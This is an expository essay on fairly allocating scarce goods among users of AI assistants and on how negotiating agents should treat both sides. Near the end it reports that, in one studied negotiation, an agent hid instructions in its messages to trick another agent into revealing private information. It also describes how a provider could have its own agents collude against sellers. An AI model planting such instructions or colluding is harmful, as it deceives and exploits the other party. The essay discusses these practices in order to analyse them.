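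If people choose in several rounds and the values of what they get add up, the limit stays at √2 when the provider draws a new order each round, but rises to at least 1.5 when it keeps the first order. A provider that uses Random Priority every week should therefore draw a new order every week.

The method's main drawback is that it produces less total value than it could. The three patients' combined value averages 24.3, but it would be 29 if Ana had Friday, Ben had Thursday and Cara had Monday.

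Lotteries are harder to run when people need combinations of things. Suppose that, for the same hour, Ana needs a clinic's scanner and its nurse, Ben needs the nurse and the doctor, and Cara needs the scanner and the doctor. Any two patients need something in common, so the clinic can serve only one patient, and equal chances can't exceed one third. This is true even though a half chance for each patient would keep average demand for each resource at exactly one. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*, therefore draw lots between complete allocations. They prove that there is always such a lottery in which nobody envies anyone else's chances and no other lottery would be better for someone and worse for no one. Their procedure for choosing a lottery may leave some envy and some reason to lie, but both vanish as the number of people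 grows, so the result is more reassuring for a provider with millions of users than for a clinic with three patients.

Fair chances can also lead to very unequal results, and a plain lottery could leave someone with nothing. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) describes a lottery for dividing many goods that limits this inequality. Nobody gains on average by lying, and nobody envies anyone else's chances before the draw. The draw then guarantees everyone a small amount, at least one sixth of a benchmark close to an equal share.

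### Auctions with equal budgets

An auction can measure how strongly people want something, but it favors the rich if they bid with money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could spend on shared resources. The idea comes from Ronald Dworkin, who wanted a fair division to pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's goods and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ana buys the Friday appointment for 60 and has 40 left, while Ben buys the Monday one for 10 and has 90 left. The result passes the test if Ana prefers Friday and 40 credits to Monday and 90, and Ben prefers the reverse.

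If the Friday appointment were the only thing for sale, leftover credits would be worthless, so both users would bid all 100 and the clinic would have to toss a coin. Credits work better when users want many things over time, because a high bid today means giving up something later. But a bid shows only how much Ana wants the appointment compared with the other things she could buy. Someone with a chronic illness who needs an appointment every week will run out of credits sooner than a healthy person with the same budget.

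### When serving each customer well goes wrong

A provider could do without such rules and have each assistant do its best for whoever is asking. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* (Akchen, Bozkurt and Lin, 2026) calculates how much a similar policy can lose. In the paper's model, customers arrive one at a time and a platform recommends one of several services, each with its own line. Customers see the expected wait and are less likely to accept when it is long. The platform earns money from each customer served before the period ends. A greedy platform recommends the service with the highest expected revenue from the current customer, allowing for the chance that this customer declines or isn't served in time.

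The greedy platform provably earns at least half as much as the best possible policy, but in some cases it earns hardly more than that. In those cases, it keeps recommending a valuable service that is already busy. The line never clears, so many later customers decline the recommendation, although another service could have served them.

An example shows how the loss can reach half. Suppose one customer arrives every minute. A popular specialist sees one customer an hour and earns the platform $61 for each. Every customer accepts the specialist when there is no line, but only one in 60 does when there is a line. A general clinic earns the platform $1 per customer, never has a line, and suits everybody. When the specialist is busy, recommending the specialist is worth $61/60 on average, or about $1.02, slightly more than the clinic's $1. The greedy platform therefore recommends the specialist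 to everyone until closing time gets near, and earns about $61 an hour. If it sent people to the clinic whenever the specialist was busy, it would earn $120 an hour, with $61 from the specialist and $59 from the clinic.

The greedy platform accounts for the line each customer faces, but not for how that customer lengthens the line for the next one. Akchen and colleagues also describe a method that plans the length of each line in advance and always earns at least 63% of the maximum.

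These results concern the platform's revenue, and what raises revenue isn't always good for customers. In the example, though, customers lose too, because 59 in every 60 leave without seeing anyone. A platform that plans ahead sometimes doesn't recommend the specialist to a customer who would have been willing to wait. This may be good for customers as a group, but it is awkward for an assistant that is supposed to be working for that individual customer.

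### Sharing out computing capacity

A provider fully controls one scarce good, its own computing capacity. Chatbot companies commonly limit how much each user can do in a given period and sell larger allowances at higher monthly prices.

Suppose a provider can run 60 large tasks at noon and 100 users each want one. A task run at noon is worth 10 to any user. Waiting until evening lowers that to 2 for the 30 users whose tasks are urgent and to 9 for the other 70. If the provider picks 60 users at random, the total value is 876 on average. If it runs the urgent tasks first, the total is 960.

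The provider could ask users whether their task is urgent, but everyone would rather have the result at noon, so everyone has a reason to say yes. If all of them do, the total is 876 again. Selling the 60 places to subscribers doesn't raise the total either, unless people with urgent tasks are more likely to subscribe. It does bring in money, which the provider can spend on more chips. Only more capacity would give all 100 users their result at noon.

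*Virtual Agent Economies* mentions priority slots for running tasks as one thing agents could bid for with equal budgets. If each user had 18 priority credits and about nine urgent days a month, everyone could cover their urgent days with credits left over. As long as those days didn't coincide too often, the provider would get close to 960 without asking anyone how urgent a task was.

Real tasks also need different mixtures of processors, memory and network capacity, which makes these resources harder to divide well. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) studies rules that give all users at least as much as they would get from an equal split and no reason to lie about their needs. In its worst case, any such rule delivers only a third of the total welfare of the best fair division when there are three kinds of resource, and a quarter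 when there are four. Adding a lottery doesn't improve this guarantee, though ordinary cases may be much better.

### Why users would mislead the system

A user with separable preferences gains nothing by misleading the assistant. But when a system divides something between several users, a user can gain by exaggerating, as those who call every task urgent do.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a robot that serves several people and has to learn what they want by watching them. If the robot served only one person, they would share a goal, and the person would have every reason to teach it accurately. With several people, the robot tries to maximize their combined utility while each person cares about their own.

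Of the two people who share a thermostat, one wants 18°C and the other wants 22°C. Each controls it alone for ten days, and the system then holds it at the average of their two settings, which is 20°C if both are honest. If the second person sets it to 26°C during their ten days, the average becomes 22°C, which is exactly what they want. They lose 4 points a day for ten days by overheating the room, then gain 2 points a day for as long as the system keeps that setting. Lying leaves them better off if the system runs for more than 20 days afterwards.

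Fickinger and colleagues use this drawback of lying to make people more honest. This works when people live with their own demonstrations for long enough. When the demonstrations matter very little compared with what comes later, they apply an older theorem by Allan Gibbard. It implies that a rule that involves no chance and always gives each person one best way to behave, whatever the others do, must either limit the result to two possibilities or let one person decide. In a small simulated world, they also tested a standard method for inferring goals from behavior. One simulated person did best by behaving honestly when paired with one partner and by misleading the system when paired with another.

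The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences. The thermostat is an easier case because each person has one favorite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. The system could choose the median of the two requests and a default of 20°C. If the requests are 18°C and 22°C, it chooses 20°C, and raising the second request to 26°C doesn't change the result. Neither person can gain by exaggerating, but the rule doesn't account for how much each of them minds the cold.

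Wojtowicz and colleagues prove similar results for a single AI model that serves many people. One honest procedure is to hold a separate vote on each question the model will face, counting which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Another is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and gives the model that person's preferences. The provider doesn't have to hold a real lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give each person the same welfare the lottery would give them on average.

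Giving users no reason to misreport their preferences can lower the total benefit, though. With the 60 users who each get 1 from direct answers and the 40 who each get 3 from answers with caveats, random dictatorship gives direct answers 60% of the time, for an expected total of 36 + 48 = 84. That is better than the 60 a majority vote produces, but the best single policy, always adding caveats, would produce 120.

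People can also mislead a provider earlier, when they rate answers for its training. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) that takes the median of the estimates from different raters, which limits how much any one rater can gain by rating dishonestly. No known formula describes every procedure that keeps people honest when options are compared by their average utility, even in simple cases that economists have studied for decades.

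*Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) describes a different kind of scheme, in which people gain or lose credits according to how their claims affect others. Suppose a weekly slot is worth 10 to Ana in half of all weeks and nothing in the rest, and the same is independently true for Ben. The slot goes to whoever says they need it, and to Ben if they both do or neither does. Before Ben says anything, Ana can expect 2.5. If he says he needs it, her expectation falls to 0, so he owes her 2.5 credits. If he says he doesn't, it rises to 5, so she owes him 2.5. Claiming a need he doesn't have would leave Ben 5 credits worse off than telling the truth, and he would get a slot that is worth nothing to him. Ana can count on an average of 2.5 if she is honest, whatever Ben does. But the provider has to know in advance how often each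 of them really needs the slot, and credits are worth having only if they can buy something later.

### Loyalty and even-handedness

Under these rules, a provider considers all its users together, but each user expects an assistant to be on their side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have built and tested most agents as if only one person were involved, even though companies already sell agents that deal with other people. For example, Pine AI's agent disputes bills over the phone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices.

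Anthropic is consulting law firms about this problem, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish summary of an October *Financial Times* report. The company reportedly wants to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. It has considered having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment on the report, but wrote in April that the policy and legal frameworks for AI that makes deals for people didn't yet exist.

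As Colliander describes, Anthropic's report on its book market compares AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. These standards mostly protect the agent's own user and don't settle what the agent owes the person on the other side.

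In that market, the agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher than the more considerate ones on a scale from 0 to 1, so users lost very little by having a considerate agent. They would lose more when two people bargain over a single price.

Being fair to both sides could mean giving them the same treatment or the same result. The seller of the folding bike would accept as little as $30, and the buyer would pay up to $80. Equal treatment means both assistants run on the same model, follow the same rules against lying, and keep their own user's limit secret. An equal result means a price of $55. Equal treatment is easier to reconcile with loyalty, because each assistant can still argue for its own user. To guarantee an equal result, the provider would have to use what both users had told their assistants in confidence, and the seller might reasonably object to losing the chance to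 sell for $70.

Two users with rival interests can consent to a mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) places a confidential language model between two real parties. The model owes duties to both and can propose a replacement for their deal, but the original deal stands unless both accept the new one. This is a better use of a provider's position than secretly coordinating the two assistants, because each person knows that the mediator also serves the other.

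The same paper summarizes a legal debate about whether a digital company can owe such duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that calling it a fiduciary may do little except delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that the law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. Tuch makes a good case that the duties can exist in law, but a company would still be tempted to break them when its users couldn't tell.

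### The case against giving a provider this power

A provider that sets the rules between its users may have interests of its own. If it takes a 10% commission on the bike, it earns $7.90 at a price of $79 and $3.10 at $31, so it gains if the seller's assistant bargains a little better. A provider that sells two grades of assistant also gains from the contest for a prize, because each rival buys the better one mainly to keep up with the other. Users would struggle to notice either bias, since people in Anthropic's earlier market couldn't tell when a weaker model had represented them.

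The provider can also help its users at other people's expense. In the example of the clinic that auctions its Friday slot, Ana's agent had to pay Ben's to bid low. A provider that ran both agents could tell both to bid zero and toss a coin for the slot, which would leave the clinic with nothing. With enough users, the provider could also hold down what landlords or used-car dealers receive. Buyers who agreed on this among themselves would be forming a cartel, and doing it through a shared assistant has the same effect on the seller.

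A software company also has no special right to make many of these choices. Whether a patient in severe pain should go before one who has waited longer is a medical and moral question, and the clinic is accountable to its patients for how it is answered. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the policy that maximizes total welfare while keeping each person's or group's losses below a set limit, but someone has to choose that limit before the method can be used.

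A defender of the provider could reply that even if it sets no rule, its assistants will compete for appointments, which also favors some users over others. This is a good argument for rules against waste and deception, such as a limit on repeated calls or a ban on invented emergencies, since such rules leave the choice between patients to the clinic, but a much weaker one for letting the provider choose the patient. Publishing the rules would help users and outsiders check that the provider applies them equally to everyone.

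### When rivals use different providers

A provider's rules apply only to its own assistants. Suppose Ana's provider allows one call to the clinic and Ben's allows ten. If their chances are proportional to the number of calls, Ana's chance of getting the appointment is 1 in 11. Her provider's limit saves her some effort but makes her likely to lose the appointment, so she has a good reason to switch to Ben's provider. Providers therefore face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as their users when they decide how many calls to allow.

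Planning ahead for users as a group also becomes harder. An assistant achieves little by keeping a specialist's waiting list short for later users if another company's assistants fill it.

A provider can make sure that two of its own users have equally good assistants when they negotiate with each other, but not when one of them negotiates with someone using another company's assistant. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max bargain as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Swapping the buyer and seller within a pair of models changed the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. The paper also notes that how a model divides the gains with a copy of itself doesn't show how it will do against a different model, so a provider that tested its assistants only against each other would learn little about how they would do against another company's.

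Other companies' agents may also cheat. In one negotiation that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, an agent hid instructions in its messages to trick the other side's agent into revealing private information. A provider can forbid its own assistants to do this and train them to resist it, but it can't stop a competitor's assistant from trying. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Such norms would protect people much better if several companies adopted them.

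Whoever controls the scarce good can do more, because everyone who wants it has to follow the same rules. A clinic can take requests until noon and then hold a lottery or put the sickest patients first, no matter which company's assistant sent each request. Calling ten times then gives Ben no advantage over Ana. The clinic must still make sure each patient enters only once, since an assistant that can make ten calls can probably fill in ten forms.
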